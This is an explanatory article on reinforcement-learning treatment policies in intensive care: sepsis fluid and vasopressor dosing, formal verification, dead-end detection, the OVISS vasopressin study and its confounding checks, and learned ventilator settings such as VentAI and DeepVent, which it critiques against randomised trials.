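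The policies' departures from doctors' practice varied widely in quality from region to region. In region 2, patients had slightly low blood pressure but otherwise fairly normal results. Doctors tended to give a vasopressor, while two of the three policies recommended no treatment, which seems reasonable. In region 6, patients had already received a lot of fluid and vasopressor and were on high levels of oxygen, yet the recommendation was to give more of both, although extra fluid could end up in their lungs.

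The most worrying advice came from two of the policies, which recommended no treatment in regions 17 and 18, where blood pressures were lowest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that treatment appeared to make little difference. Gottesman and colleagues had seen policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients in their study, and attributed this to a lack of examples. That explanation fits less well here, because each available treatment had been reasonably common. Confounding by indication could still produce such advice if the treated patients were the sickest even within these regions.

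To find out why doctors had acted differently from the policy, the team read the clinical notes of 50 patients. The notes contained plans, such as reducing the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for particular decisions. A readable policy makes it easy to find where it disagrees with doctors, but people still have to work out which was right.

A list of 19 recommendations can also hide problems in how researchers constructed it. A visit to a region counted as "fluid and vasopressor" if the patient received both at any point before leaving it. Patients who stayed longer in a bad condition had more time to receive both, so the combination could look worse than it was.

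### Formal verification

Formal verification calculates exactly what a policy would do within a mathematical model. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies it to a standard sepsis benchmark with 716 patient states and 25 dose combinations. The benchmark was built from about 17,000 records in much the same way as the AI Clinician. The COOL-MC program combines verification with methods for finding which inputs a policy relies on.

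In a small example from the paper, one treatment leads to survival 30% of the time and to a second state 70% of the time, from which 80% of patients survive. The chance of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Another treatment leads to the second state 40% of the time and otherwise to death, so the chance of survival is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The verifier does this calculation for every state and can find the best and worst results any policy could achieve. It can also calculate more specific probabilities, such as the chance that a patient survives without ever having a high SOFA score.

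In the benchmark, the best possible policy saves 87.5% of patients and the worst saves 63.3%. Under any policy, at least 53% of patients pass through a state with low blood pressure. Gross trained a neural network that reached the maximum of 87.5%, but the network did not discover an optimal policy on its own. It first learned to imitate one that the verifier had already found, and during further training a filter replaced any action that was not optimal.

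The network's perfect score did not reveal how heavily it relied on the previous dose. In 93.4% of the states, the most influential of its 47 inputs was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the network had learned to continue or adjust the last dose while making little use of information about the patient's condition. That approach could fail in a hospital where doses are related differently to how ill patients are. A less worrying possibility is that, with only 716 fixed states to tell apart, the network used the previous dose mainly to identify which state it was in.

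A proof of this kind holds only for the model. The benchmark uses records from 2001 to 2012, and its creators warn against using it to guide medical practice. Even the model's limits on survival look doubtful. The worst possible dosing still saves 63% of patients in the model, probably because the records contain few examples of truly terrible treatment, not because such treatment would be fairly safe. The verified policy also gives more than half of patients the highest fluid dose without a vasopressor at some point, which fits poorly with the AI Clinician's general preference for less fluid and more vasopressor. The proof can't establish which of the two policies is better for real patients.

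### Learning which treatments to avoid

Recognising a bad treatment may not require good estimates for all the alternatives, as finding the best one does. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues therefore trained a system to identify treatments to avoid (*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, 2021). They define a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows.

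Their rule is that the more likely a treatment is to lead to a dead-end or immediate death, the less often a policy may choose it. If the probability is 80%, the policy may choose that treatment at most 20% of the time. To estimate the risk, the system learns a value Q_D, with a reward of −1 for death, 0 for everything else, and no discounting. If a treatment has a Q_D of −0.8, at least 80% of patients will die after it, even with the best possible care from then on. The rule is then

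π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

which here gives a limit of 0.2. This limit is safe if Q_D is correct, because the chance of entering a dead-end can't be greater than the chance of eventually dying. A second value, Q_R, uses a reward of +1 for recovery and serves as a cross-check.

In practice, both values are estimated from old records. Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 sepsis patients from Boston and raised a red flag when Q_D fell to −0.25 or below and Q_R to 0.75 or below. They chose these thresholds to balance missed deaths against false alarms. A red flag is therefore much weaker evidence of a dead-end than a Q_D of −1, the value at a true dead-end.

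The system flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Fatemi and colleagues interpret the flagged treatments as harmful. But the test shows only that flags predict death. Doctors give large doses to patients who are already dying, and the system would flag those doses even if they did no harm.

The researchers also compared 77 survivors with 74 non-survivors around the time of their first flag. The two groups had similar SOFA scores and estimated values before the flag, so the researchers concluded that the groups were not inherently different and that treatment may have played a role. However, a patient gets a flag when the estimated values cross a threshold, so lining patients up by their first flag will tend to make those values similar. The groups could still have differed in ways that the records missed.

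Death here meant the last record of a patient who did not survive, which could be when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. Some apparent dead-ends may therefore reflect a decision to let the patient die rather than a point at which the illness became untreatable.

A follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023), estimated the whole range of possible outcomes and raised flags based on the average of the worst ones. On 6,188 newer patients from the same hospital, this gave warnings about 10 hours earlier on average, and the AUROC for separating those who died from those who survived rose from 0.66 to 0.79. Most of that improvement didn't require the new idea, because adding a standard penalty against overestimating rare actions raised the original method's AUROC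 to 0.77. Killian and colleagues don't claim that the flagged treatments caused the deaths, so although the system may be useful as an alarm, its flags aren't enough to justify withholding a drug.

### When a true discovery fails the check

All of these checks except formal verification and the dead-end method compare a policy with what doctors already believe. This catches errors, but a real discovery may also contradict those beliefs. For instance, lactate can also be high because a failing liver clears it slowly. If extra fluid and vasopressor did not help these patients, a policy that held the dose steady would be right, but the lactate test would mark it as faulty.

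The rule against untreated low blood pressure carries a similar risk. Doctors don't agree on how low is dangerous, and randomised trials have found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets. Perhaps some stable patients do better if doctors tolerate a lower pressure and spare them the side effects of treatment. Festor and colleagues built their rule into the reward, so retraining would remove any sign of this from the policy before anyone could examine it. Applying the rule after training would at least let people see where the policy disagrees with it.

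Suppose that out of 100 unusual recommendations, 5 are real improvements and 95 are errors. A check rejects 90% of the errors, but also 60% of the improvements because they look wrong to doctors. Two improvements and about 10 errors remain. The check was worth doing because it raised the share of good recommendations from 5% to about 17%, but most of the recommendations that passed are still wrong, and three of the five improvements were lost.

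Passing a check is weak evidence of benefit, partly because plausible explanations are easy to find. Komorowski and colleagues defended the AI Clinician's more frequent use of vasopressors on the grounds that too much fluid is harmful. Zhang and colleagues cited the same danger, along with a general trend towards less treatment in intensive care, to explain why their policies used vasopressors in fewer situations than doctors did. Both systems learned from the Boston database, but they covered different patients and defined the problem differently, so both could be right. The danger of too much fluid can't show that either is, because it has been used to justify both more vasopressor use and less. Early vasopressors in sepsis also made good physiological sense, but the large trials found that they didn't reduce deaths.

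The limit on sudden dose changes deserves more trust than the expectation that treatment should rise with lactate, because it is based on how quickly norepinephrine leaves the body, which researchers can measure directly. The lactate rule comes from clinical guidelines, which often have weak evidence behind them. A hospital could reasonably block a dose that breaks a rule based on measured physiology. If a dose breaks a rule based on guidelines, it needs a closer look at the patients concerned, and then a trial if it still seems promising.

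## Earlier vasopressin in septic shock

The AI Clinician chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. A newer system decides only when a patient already on norepinephrine should also start vasopressin. Its developers published more checks for confounding than is usual in such studies, and randomised trials have tested vasopressin.

Norepinephrine is a catecholamine, one of a group of drugs and hormones that includes adrenaline. High doses can strain the heart and suppress the immune system, according to Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. Vasopressin is a hormone that narrows blood vessels through different receptors from those norepinephrine uses, and patients with septic shock tend to have too little of it. Adding vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine, but it can cut off blood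 to the fingers or the gut.

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests, with moderate certainty, adding vasopressin for patients on "escalating doses" of norepinephrine, but its recommendation doesn't specify the norepinephrine dose at which to start. The 2021 edition mentioned that some doctors start when norepinephrine reaches 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min). A policy can therefore differ greatly from usual practice without contradicting the guideline.

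### One decision an hour

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained the system on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They tested it on another 628 patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others. The outside data are less broad than they appear, because 208 of the 227 hospitals contributed only 910 patients in total, about four each.

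The team divided each stay into 1-hour steps, starting an hour after the onset of shock and ending after 120 hours at the latest. The state combined fixed facts such as age with 14 measurements that could change every hour. At each step the action was either to start vasopressin or to wait. The system did not choose a dose or decide when to stop the drug. It learned by fitted Q-iteration, which uses the same target as Q-learning but repeatedly fits a prediction model to all the records at once. The discount factor was 0.99 per hour.

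The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website that appraises intensive care research, lists the points that made up the reward:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next 6 hours | +1 |
| Low mean arterial pressure rises to 65 mmHg or more within 4 hours | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next 6 hours | +3 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next 4 hours | +1 |
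| Death, counted in the final hour | −20 |

The Bottom Line points out that a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours gets the same score for survival as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours (44 − 20 = 24). Discounting doesn't fix this, because a patient who stays in shock for 120 hours and then dies scores about 64, compared with 21 for the patient who moves to a ward after a day. A learner could therefore favour a treatment because it is common in long stays.

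The reward also favours vasopressin for its well-known effects. The drug raises blood pressure, which earns a point, and doctors can then lower the norepinephrine, which earns another. The original SOFA score counts norepinephrine above 0.1 µg/kg/min as worse organ failure but does not include vasopressin, so replacing one drug with the other can earn three more. A policy can earn all these points without changing the patient's chance of survival. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) warn in *ABC'S of AI* that such small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death.

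### Vasopressin for most patients

In the outside hospitals, the rule would have given vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients as the doctors did.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

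The rule changes who gets vasopressin more than when they get it. Most coverage of the study described the rule as earlier vasopressin, but the median start moved by only an hour, and in the Boston data the rule started the drug an hour later than the doctors did. The two columns describe different groups of patients, and the rule's group includes thousands with milder shock who never received vasopressin. Adding them would lower the median norepinephrine dose even if nobody else's treatment changed.

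The rule also seems less radical when compared with practice at the California hospitals it learned from. Doctors there typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14, below the rule's 0.20, while doctors in the Pittsburgh hospitals waited until 0.6. So the rule may differ from Pittsburgh practice on dose partly because it learned from California doctors' habits. But those doctors gave the drug to only 25% of patients, so habit doesn't explain the rule's 87%. The 87% might arise because OVISS offered its learner only vasopressin. When Gottesman and colleagues let a learner choose only whether to intubate, it recommended intubation for patients who needed more care of some other kind.

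### An odds ratio of 0.81

The rule scored an estimated 31 points of reward higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). This number is hard to interpret because the differences for the five components of the reward range from 25 to 35 and add up to 149, so they are evidently on a different scale from the total. Among the 628 California patients held back for testing, the difference was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129.

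Few patients were treated exactly as the rule recommended. Of the 2,362 who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it at some point, 338 started it in the recommended hour. If these counts refer to the outside hospitals, another 509 patients neither received the drug nor had a recommendation for it, which makes about 850 matches among 10,217 patients. That is far more than the handful available for some sepsis policies, but more than half of the matched patients never received vasopressin, so they provide no evidence about when to start it.

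Kalimouttou and colleagues therefore added a second analysis that used every hour of every stay. They marked each hour as concordant if the doctor had done what the rule advised, then estimated how concordance related to death. To adjust for differences between patients, they weighted each record by the inverse of the probability of the treatment the patient received.

The invented drug example from the first section shows how this works. Of 100 severely ill patients, 80 got the drug and 32 of them died, while 10 of the 20 untreated patients died. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each untreated patient a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. After weighting, each group represents 100 patients, with 40 deaths among the treated and 50 among the untreated. The same step for mildly ill patients gives 5 deaths with the drug and 10 without it, so the drug no longer looks harmful. The correction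 works only because the records include severity.

After this weighting, the odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) when care agreed with the rule. About 41% of the outside patients died. An odds ratio of 0.81 would lower that to roughly 36%, a large effect for a drug that most of these hospitals already used.

Patients treated according to a rule can survive more often for reasons unrelated to the rule. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they didn't. After adjustment for the SOFA score and other factors, the odds ratio for death when the protocol was followed was about 0.44. This association is much stronger than the one in OVISS,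 and the rule is simple enough for a person to remember. But 63 of the 98 patients treated according to protocol had never reached the threshold, so their shock was milder. As de Nadal acknowledges, confounding could explain the difference in mortality.

That bias should work against the OVISS rule, which recommends vasopressin for nearly everyone, so mildly ill patients who recovered without the drug often count as cases where treatment departed from the rule. Other biases could favour the rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that doctors who start vasopressin early may also be watching their patients more closely. Doctors may decide not to add a second drug for a patient they expect to die, which would make going without vasopressin look dangerous. The study's exclusions, for missing laboratory results and repeat episodes of shock, would not remove these patients.

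### Testing for hidden confounders

The first of the study's checks was an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

To calculate E from an odds ratio below 1, we invert the ratio and, when deaths are common, take its square root to approximate the risk ratio. This gives √(1/0.81), or 1.11, and an E of 1.46, which matches the published figure. A hidden factor could therefore produce the whole association if it made agreement with the rule 1.46 times as likely and its absence made death 1.46 times as likely. If both figures were 1.27, that would be enough to extend the confidence interval to 1. The paper describes a factor that raises both agreement and mortality, but such a factor would hide a benefit rather than create the appearance of one.

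Whether such a factor exists is a medical question and can't be determined from the formula. One candidate is how soon a surgeon drains an abscess or removes an infected device. A team that does this promptly may well start vasopressin promptly too, and OVISS recorded neither the source of the infection nor the time of such procedures. Murray and colleagues add the choice of antibiotic, and conclude that fairly small hidden differences could influence the results.

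Treatment at well-staffed hospitals could also match the rule more often, and those hospitals could lose fewer patients. When the researchers added features of the hospital and the intensive care unit to the model, the odds ratio in the Pittsburgh data was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). They call this consistent with the main result. The estimate is in the same direction, but the interval now includes 1, which would mean no effect.

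The researchers then ran two falsification tests, which look for an association where there shouldn't be one. The first used a negative outcome, an event that the treatment cannot affect. They chose whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour, and found no clear association with the rule (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). This test could expose a coding error or an artifact of dividing the data into hourly steps, but it is almost useless for detecting confounding, because a patient who is sicker than the records show is as likely to die in hour 8 as in hour 7.

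The second test used a negative exposure, a made-up rule of starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock in every patient. Agreement with this rule was not associated with lower mortality (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). This test is more informative because it shows that the method doesn't find a benefit for every rule. But the patients who got vasopressin within two hours were probably among the sickest, so confounding would have biased this result towards harm, and the test could miss a bias in the opposite direction for the learned rule. Starting at two hours is also a real treatment, so if early vasopressin saved lives in general, the made-up rule should have captured some of the benefit.

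Restricting the analysis to certain patients can also reduce confounding. Results were similar among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who received it at some point. This restriction excludes patients whose doctors had a reason never to give the drug, but doctors still chose when to start it. Among patients who started it within 12 hours, agreement with the rule made no clear difference. Half of all treated patients started within 5 hours, so the exact hour seems not to have mattered much for most treated patients.

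### Results that depend on the settings

The association with mortality weakened when Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the system with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, giving an odds ratio of 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). A reasonable defence is that at 0.95 per hour, a death three days away counts for only 2.5% of its full value, compared with 48% at 0.99, so survival has little influence on what the system learns.

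The results were no longer statistically significant with 2-hour time steps. Longer steps blur small differences in timing, but that should matter less for a rule that differs from medical practice mainly by giving vasopressin to many more patients.

Weighting the parts of the reward equally also made the result non-significant. The Bottom Line takes this to mean equal weights for everything except mortality, a small change that should not undo a robust finding. Murray and colleagues think it also made death count for less, which would be a poor test of a rule meant to save lives. They would have preferred a version in which the smaller rewards could never outweigh a death. On either reading, the published benefit depends on one set of reward points that nobody derived from data or patients' preferences.

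The learned rule beat three simple ones, which were starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, or when blood pressure is still low after 12 hours. Murray and colleagues object that all three start later than current guidance suggests. They propose comparing the learned rule with earlier thresholds, such as a lactate of 2 mmol/L, a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 µg/kg/min, or 6 hours of shock. If one of those did as well, hospitals would not need the algorithm.

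Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the true effects and that bedside use would require randomised trials. They do not appear to have published a reply to the specific criticisms.

### Vasopressin in randomised trials

The Vasopressin and Septic Shock Trial (VASST, 2008) randomly assigned 778 patients to low-dose vasopressin or additional norepinephrine, without patients or staff knowing which. After 28 days, 35.4% of the vasopressin group and 39.3% of the norepinephrine group had died, a difference that chance could explain.

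The result that fits OVISS comes from patients with less severe shock, who needed less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute (about 0.19 µg/kg/min for an 80-kilogram adult). *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that 28-day mortality among them was 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% without it. But a test of whether the drug's effect differed between milder and more severe shock gave p = 0.10, which is weak support for treating the two groups differently. VASST also provides little evidence about the first hours, because patients started the study drug an average of 11.9 hours after they qualified for the trial, according to NEJM Clinician.

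VANISH (2016), a trial of 409 patients, gave vasopressin sooner. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the median norepinephrine dose at the start was about 0.16 µg/kg/min, lower than the OVISS rule's median. Even so, deaths within 28 days again did not differ significantly (30.9% on vasopressin and 27.5% on norepinephrine). Fewer patients on vasopressin needed dialysis or similar treatment (25.4% compared with 35.3%).

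OVISS also found less dialysis (odds ratio 0.47), which supports the idea that vasopressin protects the kidneys. The published confidence interval, 0.46 to 0.49, is too narrow to trust. At most 1,923 of the outside patients had dialysis, and even a simple comparison with that many cases would give an interval of about 0.43 to 0.51.

Murray and colleagues report that pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). OVISS implies a benefit at the optimistic end of that range, but the trials compared the drug with no vasopressin or with later use, not with a rule that chooses when each patient starts it.

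A much closer test of earlier vasopressin was under way when OVISS appeared. Peltan and colleagues ran the VASSPR trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, which switched between two strategies every month. Nurses were to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine under one strategy and 0.4 under the other. The OVISS rule's median lies between these thresholds, and the higher one is close to the doctors' 0.37. Individual doctors could still depart from the assigned strategy.

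Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reported in October that the trial found no benefit from the earlier start among 3,959 patients. The original plan was for 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. If starting earlier alone could produce a benefit as large as the one in OVISS, this trial, at nearly twice its planned size, would probably have found it, unless many doctors ignored the assigned strategy.

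This undercuts the most common interpretation of OVISS, that earlier vasopressin improves outcomes. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor interviewed for CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, interpreted the study this way but did not think it showed that the algorithm decides better than doctors. Given VASSPR's results, any benefit would have to come from the algorithm's choice of whom to treat and when, which is the part she doubted. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* (2025) reports that outcomes were worse when doctors started vasopressin earlier than under the algorithm's rule. This would fit if each patient benefits only when the drug is started within a short period. It would also fit if doctors had rushed to give the drug to patients who were collapsing.

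No trial has compared care with and without the OVISS rule. In December 2025, the researchers were planning to introduce it in hospitals, but no registered trial of it had appeared by late 2026. The Cleveland Clinic is recruiting 300 patients for a pilot in which an alert prompts doctors to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is either 10 to 20 or 20 to 35 micrograms a minute, according to the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*. The pilot will test whether software can be used to run such a comparison at the bedside. Its alerts use fixed dose ranges, but a later trial could use the same method to test the OVISS rule.

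## Ventilator settings that differ from bedside practice

Ventilation, unlike vasopressin use, has a fairly specific protocol supported by a large randomised trial, but doctors often don't follow it. A learned policy that departs from what doctors do may therefore follow the protocol more closely than they do, or it may depart from the protocol too.

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone. Three of its settings matter most here:

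- *Tidal volume* is the amount of air in each breath. Too much overstretches the lungs.
- *PEEP* (positive end-expiratory pressure) is the pressure left in the lungs after the patient breathes out. If it is too low, small air sacs collapse and reopen with each breath, which injures them. If it is too high, it can overexpand parts of the lungs and disturb the circulation.
- *Oxygen fraction* is the share of oxygen in the gas, from 21% (ordinary air) to 100%. High levels can be toxic.

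Doctors scale the tidal volume to height, because a heavier person doesn't have bigger lungs. For a man, the predicted body weight in kilograms is 50 + 0.91 × (height in centimetres − 152.4). A man 175 cm tall therefore counts as 70.6 kg, and 6 ml/kg means about 420 ml per breath. In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the usual targets as 6 ml/kg and a pressure in the full lung below 30 cmH₂O (centimetres of water). They cite a study in which only about 37 to 42% of patients received lung-protective ventilation.

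The main evidence for smaller breaths comes from patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid. An American trial published in 2000 compared breaths of 6 ml/kg with breaths of 12 ml/kg, then an ordinary volume. It found that 31.0% of patients given the smaller breaths died, compared with 39.8% of the others. The evidence is weaker for patients without ARDS. Guidelines advise less than 8 ml/kg for them, but PReVENT, a Dutch trial published in 2018, found no difference in time off the ventilator between low and intermediate volumes.

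### VentAI

Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, built VentAI much as Komorowski and colleagues had built the AI Clinician. They took 11,943 periods of ventilation from the Boston database, recorded between 2001 and 2012, and divided up to 72 hours of each into 4-hour windows. They used 44 features to cluster the windows into 650 states. Each of the three ventilator settings had seven ranges, which gives 343 possible actions. They trained the policy by Q-learning, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death.

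The paper mostly reports relative changes, such as a 202.9% increase in how often tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 ml/kg are chosen. Combined with the paper's counts, these changes give the following shares of the 36,225 decisions in the Boston test data.

| Setting | Range | Doctors | VentAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume (ml/kg) | Below 2.5 | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| | 2.5–5 | 0.1% | 6.8% |
| | 5–7.5 | 17.0% | 51.5% |
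| | 7.5–10 | 62.0% | 30.5% |
| | Above 10 | 19.0% | 8.8% |
| PEEP (cmH₂O) | 0–5 | 44.6% | 32.5% |
| | 5–7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| | 7–9 | 7.8% | 11.9% |
| | Above 9 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| Oxygen fraction | Up to 50% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| | 50–55% | 5.1% | 12.3% |
| | Above 55% | 6.2% | 2.5% |

VentAI's largest change was to lower tidal volume from the doctors' 7.5–10 ml/kg to 5–7.5 ml/kg, which is closer to the protocol. This is hardly a new idea, since the trial supporting low volumes came out before these patients fell ill. Peine and colleagues expect that doctors today would be closer to VentAI's advice. The slow adoption of low volumes may also have biased the result. If doctors used them more each year while the rest of intensive care improved, patients on low volumes would have survived more often partly because they were treated later.

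Doctors chose tidal volumes of 2.5 to 5 ml/kg in 47 of the 36,225 decisions, while VentAI would have chosen them in 2,453. The training data were about three times as large, so they probably held around 140 examples, spread over as many as 650 states. Peine and colleagues mention that some very ill patients may benefit from such small breaths, but 140 examples are too few to identify them. A breath below 2.5 ml/kg barely fills the airways leading to the lungs, so many records of volumes that low are probably errors.

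The advice on oxygen is harder to interpret. VentAI recommended more than 50% oxygen slightly more often than doctors gave it, but it avoided the highest range, even though a patient who needs 80% oxygen can't safely be given only 50%. Confounding by indication is likely, because doctors give the most oxygen to patients whose lungs are failing.

VentAI also changed the settings more often than doctors did, which Peine and colleagues regard as a sign of individualized care. In one patient it would have made 25 changes, compared with the doctors' 5. But a policy that bases settings on the patient's current cluster may change them whenever the patient moves to another cluster, even if little has changed medically. That patient and the other whose treatment the paper shows in detail both died. The model's estimated rewards for them under VentAI were +98 and +96, which would mean almost certain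 survival, but nobody can check these estimates.

VentAI had an estimated value of 83.3 under weighted importance sampling, compared with 51.1 for the doctors. Its estimated value was 84.1 on 25,086 periods of ventilation from other American hospitals. The doctors' figure looks low, because 15.8% of patients in the Boston data died within 90 days, which gives an average reward of 68.4 before discounting. Peine and colleagues report that their best model gained 40.9 points over the doctors' estimated value in the test data, but only 20.9 over the doctors' observed results. About half of the larger gain therefore depends on how they scored the doctors.

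Peine and colleagues argue that ventilation suits this kind of comparison because every patient on a ventilator has settings, so no policy can score well by giving no treatment. This is an advantage over the sepsis studies, but few patients may still match the policy being evaluated. Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, tried a similar method on 7,281 newer patients from the Boston hospital. Their task was much simpler, with one setting, five options and a decision every 8 hours. Of the 40 models they trained, 47.5% showed no improvement over the doctors. In the evaluation of one model that did look good, two of the 1,457 test patients had weights of 0.46 and 0.25, together 71% of the total, so the effective sample size was below 4.

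### DeepVent and the penalty on rare settings

Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the same database and three settings but replaced the clusters with a neural network. This makes rare actions more dangerous, because the network estimates a Q-value for every combination of settings, including those no doctor tried on a similar patient. Some of these estimates will be too high, and Q-learning selects them because its training target uses the highest estimate. A learner playing a game would try the overrated move, do badly and lower its estimate, but an offline learner has only recorded data and can't test the settings, so the error remains.

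Double deep Q-learning, a common remedy for overestimated action values, uses one network to choose the next action and another to estimate its value, but both learn from the same records. In Kondrup and colleagues' test, this method often recommended tidal volumes above 15 ml/kg, which is over a litre per breath for a 175 cm man, and PEEP of up to 15 cmH₂O. Its value estimates averaged above 1, the highest reward possible, and were higher still for patients with unusual measurements.

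DeepVent uses conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the error that the network minimizes. In the form Yu and colleagues give, with their temperature parameter set to 1, the penalty for each recorded decision is

α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data) ]

where the sum runs over all possible settings, a_data is the setting the doctor chose, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is a smooth stand-in for the highest Q-value. Suppose there are two settings, and the doctor's has a Q of 0.5 while an untried one has 0.9. The expression in brackets is then 0.91. If the untried setting's Q falls to 0.1, it drops to 0.51. Training therefore pushes the untried setting down, and there are no records of it to push back.

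DeepVent mostly recommended tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 ml/kg, and its oxygen levels were in the ranges that doctors used. Kondrup and colleagues chart the choices without giving percentages, so we can't tell exactly how often either method left the safe ranges. For PEEP, DeepVent mostly chose 0 to 5, the range that VentAI moved away from, although both policies were learned from the same hospital's records. Kondrup and colleagues defend this range as standard care, which usually starts at 5, while Peine and colleagues support VentAI's higher levels with two meta-analyses that favour higher PEEP in moderate or severe ARDS.

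A policy's tidal volumes can also look safe overall but be wrong for individual patients. Suppose a doctor gives 6 ml/kg to a patient with stiff lungs and 8 ml/kg to one with healthier lungs. A policy that swaps the two volumes has the same overall distribution as the doctor. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their policies' tidal volumes were similar to the doctors' overall, but often differed from what doctors gave to patients in the same condition.

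Fitted Q-evaluation gave estimated scores of 0.743 for DeepVent and 0.572 for a model trained only to imitate the doctors. The doctors scored 0.502, based on their recorded outcomes. Imitating doctors might help a little by removing odd decisions, but some of the gap between the imitator and the doctors may come from the different scoring methods.

DeepVent may also have learned little about survival. Its discount factor was 0.75 for every four hours, so at the first decision of a 72-hour record, the final reward for survival counts for 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%, of its full value. The early advice must therefore depend mainly on a smaller reward for changes in a severity score. As printed, the formula for that reward is positive when the score rises, which on the usual scale means the patient is getting sicker, though the published sign may be wrong.

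### The cost of staying close to practice

Conservative Q-learning penalizes a setting for being uncommon, whether or not it works. In a simple case, each setting has its own estimate, and the ordinary error is half the squared difference between that estimate and q(a), the average result in the records. The estimate then settles at

Q(a) = q(a) − α [ p(a)/π_b(a) − 1 ]

where π_b(a) is how often doctors chose the setting, and p(a) is its share of the total when each setting is weighted by exp Q.

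Suppose doctors give 8 ml/kg to 99% of patients, with an average result of 0.60, and 6 ml/kg to the other 1%, with a better average of 0.70. With α = 0.1, the value DeepVent used, the estimate is −0.94 for 6 ml/kg and 0.62 for 8 ml/kg, so the policy chooses 8 ml/kg. If doctors had used each volume half the time, the estimates would be about 0.70 for 6 ml/kg and 0.60 for 8 ml/kg, and the policy would choose 6 ml/kg.

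The formula doesn't include the number of patients, so the policy would still reject the better setting if there were a million records. Those records would include 10,000 patients on that setting, easily enough to notice the difference. Before 2000, doctors usually used tidal volumes of 10 to 15 ml/kg. A conservative learner trained on records from that time would have been very unlikely to recommend 6 ml/kg, which doctors adopted because of a trial.

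Yousuf and colleagues faced the same trade-off with records of 12,572 patients from Europe and the United States. Six ventilator settings gave 26,880 possible combinations, but only 1,870 occurred in the data. They limited the version that chose among ranges to those 1,870. This excluded dangerous combinations, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen, along with any good ones that nobody had tried. They then compared three learning methods. In the table, a higher closeness score means the advice was more like what doctors gave to similar patients.

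| Policy | Estimated value | Closeness to doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −8.83 | – |
| Implicit Q-learning | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| Ensemble method (EDAC) | −3.02 | −38.13 |

The further a policy departed from practice, the better it appeared to be. More cautious policies may give up some real benefit. But as Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge, fitted Q-evaluation can overestimate the value of policies that depart from practice, so the table might look the same even if the extra benefit weren't real. They think clinicians are most likely to adopt the policy closest to their own practice, which is probably true, but clinicians would also learn the least from that policy.

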